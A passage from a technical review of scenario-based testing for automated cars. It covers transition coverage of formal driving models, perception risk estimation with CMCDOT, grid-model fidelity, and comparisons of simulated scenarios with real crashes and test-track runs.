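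Marsso and colleagues list five coverage criteria, from weakest to strongest: all labels, all states, all transitions, all paths that visit no state twice, and all paths. They chose all transitions because they consider the last two criteria impractical. A graph with a loop has infinitely many paths, so no finite suite can cover them all. The driving models that Horel and colleagues checked always end in a collision or an arrival, which keeps the number of paths finite, but there can still be far too many to run.

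### Covering a whole model

A test suite generated for one test purpose leaves the rest of the model untested. For the four crossroads configurations with fixed paths, Horel and colleagues used only the purpose "collision with the pedestrian", so their suites contain no run in which everybody crosses safely. Such runs matter too, because they can reveal a perception system that raises false alarms.

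Marsso and colleagues developed a method in 2020 that finds a set of purposes for the whole model automatically. It keeps track of the "cover", which is the part of the model that the test graphs generated so far contain, and works as follows:

1. The cover starts out empty.
2. An equivalence checker compares the model with the cover. If they are equivalent, the search ends.
3. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, which is a shortest sequence of actions leading to a transition that the cover lacks.
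4. The method turns this sequence into a test purpose by making its last state accepting. TESTOR computes the complete test graph, the method adds it to the cover, and the search returns to step 2.

The method goes through the test purposes in reverse order and discards any whose graph adds nothing to the others. It then extracts a test suite from each remaining graph, and together these suites cover every transition of the model.

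In the street-crossing example, the purpose "collision with the pedestrian" covers 10 of the 22 transitions, not counting the loops for silence. One of the shortest counterexamples is "stay, car, TICK, stay", after which the pedestrian is still on the kerb and a collision is impossible. Used as a test purpose, this sequence covers the model only up to its last action, so additional, longer purposes are needed to cover the rest of the car's journey. The purpose "arrival" alone would cover all 12 transitions that the collision purpose misses.

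The method can start with test purposes that the tester supplies, or with simple ones that each target one label of the model. It can also drop the data from a counterexample, so that a move between two particular cells becomes any move by that actor. The resulting purpose covers more of the model in one step.

Marsso and colleagues tried these variants on sixteen models of protocols and distributed systems, including one of a simple autonomous car. The models had between 7 and 71,196 states.

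| Starting point for the car model | Purposes kept | Test cases | Transitions in all test cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, exact data | 3,412 | 3,412 | 410,908 | 51.8 hours |
| Nothing, data dropped | 926 | 3,091 | 542,277 | 21.7 hours |
| All labels, exact data | 5 | 5,045 | 40.9 million | 8.8 hours |
| All labels, data dropped | 2 | 2,838 | 27.9 million | 5.4 hours |
| Two purposes supplied by the tester | 2 | 2,838 | 27.9 million | 4.8 hours |

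The two supplied purposes needed no additions because they describe the only two ways to reach the model's final state. When given no purposes and using exact data, the method generated 11,440 redundant purposes in addition to the 3,412 it kept.

Using fewer purposes does not reduce the effort of running the tests, though. The test cases from the two supplied purposes have about 9,800 transitions each, while those from the 3,412 narrow purposes have about 120. A single run follows only one branch of a test case, but the large test cases also contain 364,392 transitions to an inconclusive verdict, and every inconclusive run has to be repeated.

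Test purposes that cover every label in a model can still miss many transitions. In the largest of the sixteen models, a cluster file system, the supplied purposes covered every label but only 348,327 of the 377,448 transitions, about 92 per cent. The method then generated more than 8,716 purposes to cover the rest and had not finished after 62 hours, when the researchers stopped it. For a model of a computer-controlled factory, five of the six supplied purposes were redundant. Testers evidently find it hard to judge by eye how much of a model their purposes cover.

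Horel and colleagues adopted only the suite extraction from this work and chose their test purposes by hand. At the T-crossing, where only one obstacle moves, "collision with the other car" and "arrival" together probably cover every run, as long as the car's fixed path does not lead into a building. The 79 T-crossing scenarios would then cover the whole model.

### A full suite can still leave transitions untested

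A conforming system need not produce every output that the model allows. Controller A in the braking example never warns, so its runs contain only two of the model's four transitions, even if the suite contains all four.

Marsso and colleagues also offer a stricter count of coverage that excludes transitions to an inconclusive verdict, because a tester who repeats a test until it passes or fails may never observe the outputs that trigger them. The resulting figure is lower but better reflects what the tests will exercise.

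The driving models avoid the problem in theory because they never allow two different outputs in the same state. If the simulator behaves exactly as the model predicts, running the suite once exercises every transition in it. But if smoothing turns a planned collision into a near miss, the transition labelled COLLISION remains untested even though the suite includes a scenario for it.

### Most of the operational design domain lies outside the models

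The operational design domain of an automated car is the set of conditions, including roads, traffic and weather, in which the manufacturer intends it to drive. Horel and colleagues criticise existing methods for covering only particular configurations, such as overtaking on a highway, and never testing the complete domain. Their own experiment is also limited to particular configurations. It uses three maps with at most three moving obstacles each, and each test suite covers one configuration.

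Each of the things they left out would multiply the work in its own way:

- Another road layout needs a new initial grid, new lists of moves and a matching scene in CARLA.
- Another actor multiplies the number of states.
- Another speed is a change to a list of moves, but the compiler has to generate the model again and the tool has to extract new suites.
- Weather and light do not occur in the model at all. A tester could vary them in the simulator and replay the same scenarios, but five kinds of weather would turn 9,700 runs into 48,500.
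- A finer grid distinguishes positions that the current one merges. Halving the side of a cell turns the default 100 cells into 400, and the actors need twice as many steps to cover the same distance.

The number of scenarios does not measure coverage. De Gelder and colleagues discuss two requirements that Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015: a coverage metric should be a percentage, and 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and scenarios simulated do not meet these requirements because neither has an upper limit. Transition coverage meets both, but only because it is measured against a model that an engineer has deliberately kept small.

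The metrics that de Gelder and colleagues review for coverage of the operational design domain all involve some compromise. One approach describes the domain with a list of tags, for example following ISO 34504, and counts how many scenarios carry each tag. Another divides the domain into logical scenarios and measures how much of each parameter's range the tests have covered. Because it treats each parameter separately, it can report full coverage even if no test combines high speed with poor visibility. Transition coverage can similarly miss combinations of successive choices. A third approach estimates how much of the space of possible parameter values a collection of recorded scenarios fills, but it would reach 100 per cent only with infinite data.

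All three could be applied on top of the formal models. A tester could tag each of the ten configurations and quickly see that none contains a roundabout. Transition coverage is useful for measuring how thoroughly the suite explores the crossroads, which the tags would not show. Neither measure establishes that the tests are good at finding faults. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared test methods by their effectiveness and validity and found that many do not achieve both.

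### Can a finite list of scenarios be enough?

If testers can't cover the whole domain, someone has to decide which situations to test. Regulators could publish a list, so manufacturers would know exactly what their cars have to handle. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a discussion paper from the French transport ministry with no regulatory force, examines the uses and limits of such a list.

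Since 2022, French policy had concentrated on combining descriptions of roads, actors and manoeuvres to generate as many different scenarios as possible, which seems at odds with a finite list. DGITM concedes, however, that generating scenarios does not demonstrate safety. It does not prove that the manufacturer has thought of every reasonably foreseeable situation, that the system has a response to each, or that the response is safe enough. The first limitation also applies to the formal models. TESTOR finds every way to reach a collision in a given configuration, but only once an engineer has thought of that configuration.

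DGITM's main objection to lists is that if passing the listed scenarios counted as proof of safety, the regulator would be responsible for having chosen the right ones. European law instead requires the manufacturer to consider all foreseeable situations. DGITM therefore proposes using a list to check the manufacturer's work. If a car's domain includes a listed situation that the manufacturer has ignored, the regulator has good reason to suspect that other situations are missing too. The list would name broad families of situations, such as crossing an intersection with a hidden cyclist approaching, and the manufacturer would work out the most severe cases in each.

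The ministry tried this at a seminar on 5 September 2024, where officials and technical experts drew up scenarios for seven families. Their lists went beyond the existing ones, which is some evidence that the existing ones were incomplete. A few of their scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind a stopped vehicle, would fit the grid models well. Others would be hard to express there. A crowd of pedestrians would make the model grow enormously, an opening car door is smaller than any practical grid cell, and the grid does not represent slippery roads or broken traffic lights.

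When safety depends on timing, generating every variation from a model has a clear advantage over testing only the extremes. DGITM's proposal relies on a "severity envelope", meaning that a car that responds safely to the most extreme scenarios in a family should also respond safely to milder ones, such as those with lower speeds or better visibility. This is plausible for speed and visibility, but it does not hold for timing. In the street crossing, the two extremes are a pedestrian who never steps off the kerb and one who steps forward in every round. The car hits neither of these, but it hits the pedestrians in between, who take one step and pause once. A manufacturer who tested only the extremes would find no collision.

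A list of families can thus suggest configurations, and the formal generator can work out the variations. Horel and colleagues propose basing both configurations and purposes on road accident data. That would keep the tests relevant, but accident data have their own bias. *Automated generation of test scenarios for autonomous vehicle safety* (2024), an article from the French research institute CEA-List, cites the standard ISO 21448, according to which choosing the most common situations may overlook rare but dangerous ones and a random selection may not be representative.

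### Ranking scenarios by probability

Even for a few configurations, the generator produces more scenarios than a tester may want to run. At half a minute each, 9,700 scenarios would take more than three days on one computer, and running them all on a test track would be infeasible. Testers usually rely on expert knowledge and intuition to pick the most relevant ones. In 2025, Horel and colleagues proposed a probabilistic comparison that would let testers choose by calculated measures instead, such as the probability of a collision.

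A probabilistic model checker works on a model whose choices have probabilities, and calculates how likely a run with a given property is. The street crossing can show how this works. Suppose the pedestrian steps forward with probability p in each round and otherwise stays, and let x with a state's number be the probability of a collision from that state:

```
x7 = x8 = x9 = 1          x10 = x11 = 0
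x1 = x3 = x5 = p · x7 + (1 − p) · x10 = p
x2 = x4 = x6 = (1 − p) · x7 + p · x11 = 1 − p
x0 = (1 − p) · x1 + p · x2 = 2p(1 − p)
```

These equations have the same structure as the Boolean equations TESTOR solves to find a path to the collision, except that a weighted sum replaces "or". Every run ends in either a collision or an arrival, so the probability of an arrival is 1 − x0. A collision ends the run in round 2 and an arrival ends it in round 3, so the expected duration is 3 − x0 rounds.

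A tester could then compare this crossing with a variant in which the car starts one cell further back. The pedestrian now makes three decisions before the car reaches the crossing point, and the car hits the pedestrian if they have taken exactly one step by then. The collision probability is 3p(1 − p)².

| Probability of a step, p | Collision, original | Collision, longer approach | Expected rounds, original | Expected rounds, longer approach |
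|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

With a hesitant pedestrian (p = 0.1), the longer approach produces more collisions but takes longer to simulate. With p = 0.5 or 0.9, the original is shorter and more dangerous. The ranking of the two scenarios therefore depends on p, which the street layout does not determine, so anyone who uses such a ranking has to justify the probabilities behind it.

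Counting the generated runs does not show how likely a collision is. Two of the four runs in the original crossing end in a collision, but that corresponds to a probability of one half only if the pedestrian is equally likely to step or stay. Driving data are a better source, but they are limited. De Gelder and colleagues mention estimates of how often certain types of scenario occur, based on 6,000 km of driving on public roads. Rare events will hardly appear over that distance. They also note that researchers often assume a scenario's parameters are independent, because more flexible statistical methods work poorly with many parameters. That assumption would fail for this crossing if pedestrians hesitate more when a car approaches fast, as they may well do.

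The probability of a collision within a scenario also differs from the frequency of the scenario in traffic, which de Gelder and colleagues call exposure. A child running after a ball may be very likely to end up in front of the car and still be a rare sight on a given route. To estimate how many collisions a type of scenario contributes per hour of driving, a tester has to multiply the two:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a collision in each encounter

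If a tester keeps only the scenarios with the highest collision probability, the suite may no longer contain every transition of the complete test graph. Because test cases overlap, a tester could avoid this by going through the suite from the lowest-ranked scenario up and deleting a scenario only if the remaining ones still contain all of its transitions.

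## What is under test when a scenario runs, and how is the run judged?

In the 2022 pipeline, the system under test is formally the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle's moves are inputs, like the pedestrian's, so the test case fixes the car's path and the behaviour tree makes the car follow it. No driving software decides whether to brake, so a scenario that ends in a collision doesn't test whether the car can avoid one. The part of an automated car that such a run can usefully examine is its perception, because the simulated sensors produce data regardless of how the path was chosen.

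A fixed path makes it easy to compare two versions of a perception system, because both process the same drive and any difference in their results comes from the software. However, perception errors don't affect how the car moves. In a real car, a false alarm could trigger the brakes, and the sensors would then observe the scene from positions that the fixed path never reaches. Marsso and colleagues acknowledge that a control component would enrich the car's trajectory and so affect perception too.

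### What pass and fail mean

A pass only confirms that the simulator reached the planned situation. A safe arrival is not evidence of careful driving, because an engineer scripted the car's moves.

The verdict applies to CARLA together with the translator, the controllers and the scene, so a fail isn't evidence of bad driving either. If the car doesn't hit the pedestrian in a scenario that should end in a collision, the cause may be an error in the translation or in the scene.

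The behaviour tree contains only moves, so it cannot produce this verdict. A separate program would have to compare what happened in CARLA with the outputs that Horel and colleagues define in their model, such as collisions and arrivals.

The researchers at Inria judged perception by its estimate of the risk of a collision. In principle, the model's perception grids could serve as the expected results for real perception software, but an exact comparison would be too strict. A real system may estimate probabilities for much smaller cells than the model's, and one wrong cell would cause a fail even if it made no difference to the car's safety.

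### How CMCDOT estimates collision risk

The perception system in these studies is Inria's CMCDOT, short for "Conditional Monte Carlo Dense Occupancy Tracker". Most methods of estimating risk detect objects, track each one and project its path into the future. CMCDOT skips the objects and works directly on the cells of a grid. Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

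1. A model of each sensor converts its data into a grid with a probability of occupancy for every cell.
2. CMCDOT combines the grids from all the sensors, cell by cell, using Bayesian statistics.
3. It estimates how far each cell is static, dynamic, empty or unknown. It represents the dynamic part by weighted particles, each with its own possible velocity.
4. It projects the occupied cells and the car a short time ahead, again and again, until they collide or the time limit is reached.
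5. It adds up the predicted collisions to estimate the risk over the next one, two and three seconds.

If the sensors err independently and a cell was equally likely to be free or occupied beforehand, the combination in step 2 multiplies the odds of occupancy, p / (1 − p), from each sensor. If one LiDAR gives a cell a probability of 0.8 and another gives 0.7, the odds are 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, or a probability of about 0.9. If the second LiDAR gives 0.2 instead, the odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the contradictory data leave the probability at 0.5.

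A simplified example shows how particles produce a risk estimate. A car travelling at 8 m/s is 12 metres from the point where a cyclist's path crosses its own, so it will get there in 1.5 seconds. The cyclist is 6 metres from that point. Suppose particles with 60 per cent of the weight put the cyclist's speed at 4 m/s, those with 30 per cent put it at 2 m/s, and the rest put it at zero. Only the fastest particles reach the crossing point at the same time as the car, so the estimated risk is 0 within one second and 0.6 within two or three.

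### When is the estimate correct?

A risk of 0.6 is hard to call right or wrong, because a collision either happens or does not. Quilbeuf and colleagues handle this with a threshold. At each moment of a simulation, they record CMCDOT's risk estimate rᵢ for each horizon i (one, two or three seconds). They also record a true-or-false value Cᵢ, which is true if a collision would occur within that time if everybody kept moving at their current speed. They calculate Cᵢ from the exact positions and speeds in the simulator. The property is:

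always:  (if Cᵢ is true, then 1 − rᵢ < τ)  and  (if Cᵢ is false, then rᵢ < τ)

With a threshold τ of 0.3, CMCDOT must estimate a risk above 0.7 whenever a collision is ahead and below 0.3 whenever none is. If the cyclist really is moving at 4 m/s, the estimate of 0.6 violates the property for the two-second horizon, but it would satisfy the property with τ = 0.5.

The property covers both missed dangers and false alarms, so testing it requires scenarios with and without collisions. The tester can still check CMCDOT's risk estimate when a scenario does not go to plan. For example, if smoothing turns a planned collision into a near miss, C is calculated from the near miss. For the same reason, an error in the formal model can remove useful scenarios from the suite but cannot make a correct risk estimate look wrong.

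C assumes that everybody keeps moving at their current speed. It is therefore false for a pedestrian standing on the kerb, even if the behaviour tree will send them into the road a second later. It is true for a pedestrian who is walking towards the car's path and about to pause, although no collision will follow. The property therefore tests how well CMCDOT estimates positions and speeds, not whether it can predict what people will do. A system that always satisfied the property could still warn the car too late.

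"Always" is hard to satisfy when pedestrians repeatedly pause and set off again, because C can change in an instant, while a tracker needs several measurements to recognise a change of speed. Quilbeuf and colleagues assessed a car's acceleration with a relaxed property that allows the acceleration to exceed a limit for up to one second. A similar allowance for the risk estimate would distinguish a brief delay from a lasting error.

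Hidden road users cause another problem. If a van blocks the LiDAR's view of a pedestrian, C may be true even though no perception software could detect the danger. Horel (2022), in *Validation of the Perception Components of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes comparing perception with an observability map as well as the ground truth. The map could help testers distinguish software errors from sensor limits.

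### From random scenarios to generated ones

Quilbeuf and colleagues intended the property for statistical model checking, which estimates how likely a system is to satisfy a property by running many random simulations. Their scenarios took place at a four-way crossroads in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with the type, starting position and speed of the other vehicle drawn at random. If N runs are simulated, the estimate is

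p̂ = (number of runs that satisfy the property) / N

and the tester chooses N so that p̂ differs from the true probability p by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. A standard bound for independent runs is N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of at most five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it requires 738 runs. For one percentage point, it requires 18,445.

The 2018 study gave numerical results only for a separate decision-making system. The same group's *Formal Validation of Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) then applied formal verification to CMCDOT in CARLA. It used many scenarios in which two vehicles cross an intersection, and checked the runs with XTL, a model checker in the CADP toolbox. It also added a quantitative analysis to the true-or-false results of temporal logic.

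Checking a finished run is much easier than checking a model. A simulation log, called a trace, can be treated as a transition system with a single path, in which each step contains the values measured at that moment. The model checker only has to follow this path, so the number of possible states no longer matters, but the result applies only to that run.

In 2023, Horel and eight co-authors combined trace checking with the scenario generator from 2022. PRISSMA's *Releases and publications* lists the study as an article in the *Journal of Intelligent & Robotic Systems*. Its method has four stages:

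1. The conformance test tools derive scenarios from a verified formal model and a description of a critical situation.
2. CARLA runs the scenarios, and a software bridge passes the simulated sensor data to CMCDOT.
3. A logger records CMCDOT's predictions together with the ground truth from the simulator.
4. A model checker examines the traces to assess the estimated collision risks, and a statistical analysis summarises the results.

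The combined method fills a gap in each of the earlier ones. The 2022 pipeline could produce thousands of relevant scenarios but did not evaluate the perception software in them. The 2019 method could evaluate the software, but only in scenarios with two vehicles at an intersection. With the combined method, a tester can ask for collisions, arrivals or close encounters and check CMCDOT's risk estimate in every run.

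However, the statistics need a different interpretation here, because the bound on N applies to independent random runs, whereas the generator selects test cases to cover every transition of a graph, and many of them overlap. If CMCDOT satisfied the property in 90 per cent of a generated suite, that figure would describe only the suite, and the probability of a correct estimate in traffic could be quite different. The individual violations are more informative, because a developer can replay the scenario for each one to look for the cause.

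Collision risk also covers only part of what a perception system produces. Quilbeuf and colleagues found it fairly easy to tell by eye whether an occupancy grid was right, but hard to express its quality as a number, because each metric measures only some aspects of it. PRISSMA lists another approach, a 2023 metric by Horel and colleagues based on the cost of finding a path through the grid.

### Good perception is not enough

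Even a perfect perception test doesn't show what the car would do with the information. *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, a PRISSMA project report by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, describes tests of Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the simulator SCANeR. Objects crossed the road in front of the car, and the testers recorded whether Openpilot detected them and whether it decided to brake.

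| Object | Detected at | Decision to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | 87 m | yes, at 46 m |
| Green car | 86 m | yes, at 51 m |
| Green van | 79 m | yes, at 52 m |
| Grey car | 86 m | no |
| Cow | 123 m | no |
| Horse | 106 m | no |

Openpilot detected the cow from farther away than any of the vehicles but did not brake for it. Openpilot would have done well on a test that examined only detection.

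The same tests show why driving software is harder to test than a car on a fixed path. In a standard test from the European safety programme Euro NCAP, the car in front brakes from 50 km/h to a standstill. Openpilot drove differently each time this scenario was repeated, and the speed of impact varied. A model of such software has to allow several outputs in the same situation, so the test cases would branch.

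Decisions can also be hard to judge. Quilbeuf and colleagues tested a decision-making system that chooses a car's acceleration at road intersections. With a probability of 0.9, the car crossed without stopping in the critical area, where a stationary car would block every road. They point out that a stop there could be a failure or an emergency manoeuvre, so testers would need more precise properties to tell the two apart.

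### Testing the driver

The conformance method can test driving decisions only if the ego vehicle's moves become outputs. In the street-crossing example from earlier sections, driving software would then decide after each pedestrian turn whether the car drives one cell forward or waits.

The model now also has to define correct driving. Suppose the car may always wait but must not enter cell 3 while the pedestrian is there. A suitable test purpose is now to reach a state with the pedestrian on the road and the car in cell 2, and then have the car wait, rather than to reach a collision.

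In test case A, the pedestrian stays in round 1 and steps out in round 2. This sequence relied on the car moving in both rounds. If the driving software waits in round 1, the car only reaches cell 2 at the end of round 2. The fixed sequence then ends just before the software has to decide whether to stop for the pedestrian. An adaptive test avoids this problem:

1. While the car is in cell 1, the tester keeps the pedestrian on the kerb and observes the car's move.
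2. Once the car has reached cell 2, the tester makes the pedestrian step out in the next round.
3. If the car waits, the verdict is pass. If it drives into cell 3, the verdict is fail.

If the car never leaves cell 1, the tester eventually has to stop the run without a useful result.

| | Car on a fixed path | Car controlled by driving software |
|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle's moves | inputs | outputs |
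| What the model must define | what can happen in the scene | also which driving is correct |
| Suitable test purpose | a collision | a dangerous situation and a safe response |
| Verdict if a planned or possible collision happens | pass | fail, if the model forbids it |

The condition in the last cell matters because the control model that Marsso and colleagues published lets the car collide when its radar data are out of date, so driving software that did the same would conform to the model. A useful model would have to forbid collisions that the car can avoid but permit those that no driver could prevent, such as when somebody steps out a metre ahead of a moving car. To tell them apart, it would need a rule for braking distances.

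An online test also needs a program that translates between the generator and the simulator. It would turn "step" into a command for the pedestrian, and the car's continuous motion into "drive" or "wait". Someone has to decide which of the two counts for a car rolling slowly towards the crossing. Timing is manageable in CARLA, which can pause after each simulation step until the tester has chosen the next input.

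Other road users may also have to react to the car under test. Quilbeuf and colleagues note that their decision-making system assumes other vehicles will respond to its actions, for example when two cars negotiate who goes first. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), however, the surrounding vehicles do not drive autonomously but move to meet constraints on timing or speed. This makes it easier to create a particular situation, but a vehicle that ignores the car under test may cause collisions that an ordinary driver would have prevented.

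### How far the group has got

In 2022, Marsso and colleagues planned to test the control component with online conformance testing once they had merged their two models. They would not need a new generator, because TESTOR can already construct a test case during a run.

The PRISSMA project has since tested a car that reacts, Inria's automated Renault Zoé. Gruyer and colleagues describe experiments on a test site, where the researchers added virtual vehicles to the real car's LiDAR data. CMCDOT processed the combined data, and the car could make an emergency stop. In one run, it braked and avoided a virtual fire truck. In another, a virtual bus stopped in time, but a car hidden behind it collided with the Zoé. The researchers counted a scenario as successful if the other actors influenced the Zoé's behaviour, so a run could succeed even if it ended in a collision.

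The Zoé's behaviour was not known in advance, but the virtual vehicles followed controlled trajectories, so the tests did not adapt to the car as online conformance testing would.

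## How faithful are the generated scenarios to real driving?

Generated scenarios can differ from real driving in three ways. The grid simplifies how people and vehicles move, so the simulated run may differ from the planned one. The set of scenarios may not resemble the accidents that automated cars actually have. Finally, a simulator only approximates a road, so a car that copes in simulation may fail on a real road.

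### What a grid can tell apart

In the 2022 model of Horel and colleagues, every actor fills a single cell and can turn at will. The size of a cell therefore determines which near misses the model can represent. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a pedestrian is 0.5 metres across, and each stays in the middle of its cell. Cells must be longer than 4.5 metres, or two cars in neighbouring cells of the same lane would overlap. With 5-metre cells, a car passing a pedestrian standing in the next column leaves a gap of 5 − 0.9 − 0.25 = 3.85 metres. The next wider gap is 8.85 metres, and the model cannot represent a car passing a standing pedestrian one metre away.

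Speeds come in steps too. In straight moves, two different speeds are at least one cell per tick apart.

| Cell side | Tick | Smallest difference in speed | Distance covered in one tick at 50 km/h | Narrowest pass of a standing pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 s | 18 km/h | 14 m | 3.85 m |
| 5 m | 3.6 s | 5 km/h | 50 m | 3.85 m |
| 1 m | 0.72 s | 5 km/h | 10 m | bodies overlap by 0.15 m |
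| 0.5 m | 0.36 s | 5 km/h | 5 m | bodies overlap by 0.65 m |

With one-second ticks, a pedestrian on the 5-metre grid can only stand still or run at 18 km/h. Lengthening the tick to 3.6 seconds allows a walking pace of 5 km/h but makes the timing less precise, because a car at 50 km/h then covers 50 metres between ticks.

Smaller cells improve both, but the last column shows that they aren't enough on their own. On a 1-metre grid with one-cell actors, a pass where the two bodies overlap would count as safe in the model, so the model would also need to include the actors' true outlines. With 1-metre cells, a scene 50 metres square would have 2,500 cells instead of 100, and the number of states would grow with it.

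The pauses would cause another problem on a finer grid. Suppose a pedestrian has 14.4 seconds to walk 10 metres at 5 km/h and may pause in any round. On the 5-metre grid with 3.6-second ticks, the walk takes two steps in four rounds, which the pedestrian can time in 6 ways. On the 1-metre grid, it takes ten steps in twenty rounds, which can be timed in 184,756 ways. Transition coverage needs only a fraction of these, but in many of them the pedestrian stops and starts every second or so. A finer grid therefore also needs rules about movement. Horel and colleagues suggest one that would make a vehicle take at least a certain number of cells to turn. To apply such rules, the model has to store each actor's recent moves, which adds further states.

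The model's ideal perception matters less, since CARLA's simulated sensors produce their own data, but it affects which scenarios the generator selects. The model's LiDAR detects objects up to two cells away in each direction, or about 12 metres on a 5-metre grid, while real sensors reach many times as far. If a tester asks for collisions with a pedestrian whom the model's LiDAR never detected, a real LiDAR may detect the pedestrian from the start in some of the resulting scenarios.

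### Does a planned collision still happen?

Horel and colleagues do not report how many of their 2,751 planned collisions also happened in CARLA, although a collision sensor could count them. Simple geometry gives a rough idea of which ones may not have happened.

A collision between actors crossing on straight paths is fairly robust to timing errors. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h takes about 1.7 seconds to cross the car's path, and a car at 30 km/h takes 0.6 seconds to cross the pedestrian's. The two collide if they reach the crossing point within about 1.1 seconds of each other. The collision therefore still happens if the controllers that smooth the motion delay one actor by half a second, but not if they delay it by a second and a half.

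Scenarios are more likely to change outcome at turns. In the grid model, a car makes a right-angled turn at a single point, but a car with a turning radius of 5.5 metres follows a curve that passes 2.3 metres from that point. If the model placed a collision with a pedestrian there, the car misses the pedestrian by about 1.1 metres.

A safe arrival in the model can also become a collision in the simulator. In the published model, the ego vehicle moves last in each round, so it can safely enter a cell that a pedestrian has just left. In the simulator, both move at once. If each moves one cell, the car passes about 1.4 metres behind the pedestrian on a 5-metre grid, but on a 3.5-metre grid its front corner hits the pedestrian.

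These changes matter mainly to anyone who counts scenarios, because a suite with 48 planned pedestrian collisions may produce fewer in the simulator.

### Do the scenarios resemble real accidents?

A scenario that runs exactly as planned may still rarely occur in real driving. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi proposed a way to measure this and tried it on two sets of collisions. The real collisions came from the reports that manufacturers must file when their automated cars crash in California. Of 603 reports, 282 were readable and concerned cars that were driving themselves at the time. The synthetic set contained 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public collection of scenarios. Search algorithms generated these scenarios by running the open-source driving system Apollo in LG's simulator on a map of San Francisco.

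The researchers could extract five attributes from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. They compared how often each value occurred.

| Attribute | Real collisions | Synthetic collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
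| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

Much of the difference comes from DeepScenario's search setup, which put rain in about half the scenarios and darkness in about half. DeepScenario's first author told the researchers that the simulator did not support snow or many unusual road conditions, and that it could throw a car into the air after a collision.

The second measure gave a much more favourable result. Song and colleagues turned each collision into a list of zeros and ones and calculated the distances between the lists. Removing duplicates left 24 synthetic and 40 real lists, and 17 of the synthetic lists exactly matched a real one. The average distance from a synthetic list to the nearest real list was 0.17, compared with 0.68 from a real list to the nearest other real list. They concluded that the synthetic collisions were similar to the real ones.

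This is weak evidence of realism. An exact copy matches a real crash only on five labels, such as "clear, daylight, dry, nothing unusual, rear-end", and two crashes with the same labels can differ completely in speed, angle and cause. The comparison of averages also favours the synthetic set. Because the real set has no duplicates, a real combination always differs from its nearest real neighbour, whereas a synthetic one can match a real combination exactly. Song and colleagues recommend adding the vehicles' movements and relative positions to future comparisons.

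By the first measure, the scenarios from Inria and Toronto resemble the Californian reports less than DeepScenario's do. Of their 2,751 planned collisions, 1,968 (72 per cent) involve a pedestrian, but only one of the 282 real reports does. This share follows from the test purposes that Horel and colleagues chose, and it does not make the scenarios less useful for finding faults. Hitting a pedestrian is among the worst things a car can do, and a test suite that copied the Californian proportions would consist mostly of rear-end collisions. The Californian figures also depend on where and when manufacturers chose to test, which the reports do not record.

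The proportions do matter when a tester wants to know how much safer a repair makes the car. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing a few that often cause failures.

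### From simulation to a test track

Finding out whether a car that fails in simulation also fails on the road requires a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo. They built a detailed copy of a Californian test site in LG's simulator and used the scenario language Scenic to describe one situation, in which the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The scenario had three variable parameters: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

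The researchers simulated 1,294 combinations. They called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2 per cent of cases. They then tested seven cases on the track in 23 runs, using a motor to pull a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two cases had been unsafe in simulation (F), three marginally safe (M) and two clearly safe (S).

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track, range over runs | Unsafe track runs |
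|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs that simulation had predicted to be unsafe, five were unsafe on the track (62.5 per cent), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the other fifteen, fourteen were safe (93.3 per cent). A split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred times if the predictions were unrelated to the track results, although the runs are not fully independent because they repeat only seven cases. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, where eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

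The distances agreed much less well. In case M3, the car stayed almost 6 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 2 metres on the track. Fremont and colleagues also replayed four track runs in the simulator with the pedestrian timings they had measured. The car's simulated and real paths were 0.9 to 1.4 metres apart on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. Some of the mismatch came from the track, where a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

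The researchers replayed the recordings and traced the crash to perception, as Apollo had lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, Apollo's planning had alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking them. A perception test on a fixed path, like those in the 2022 pipeline, could have revealed the perception fault but not the planning fault.

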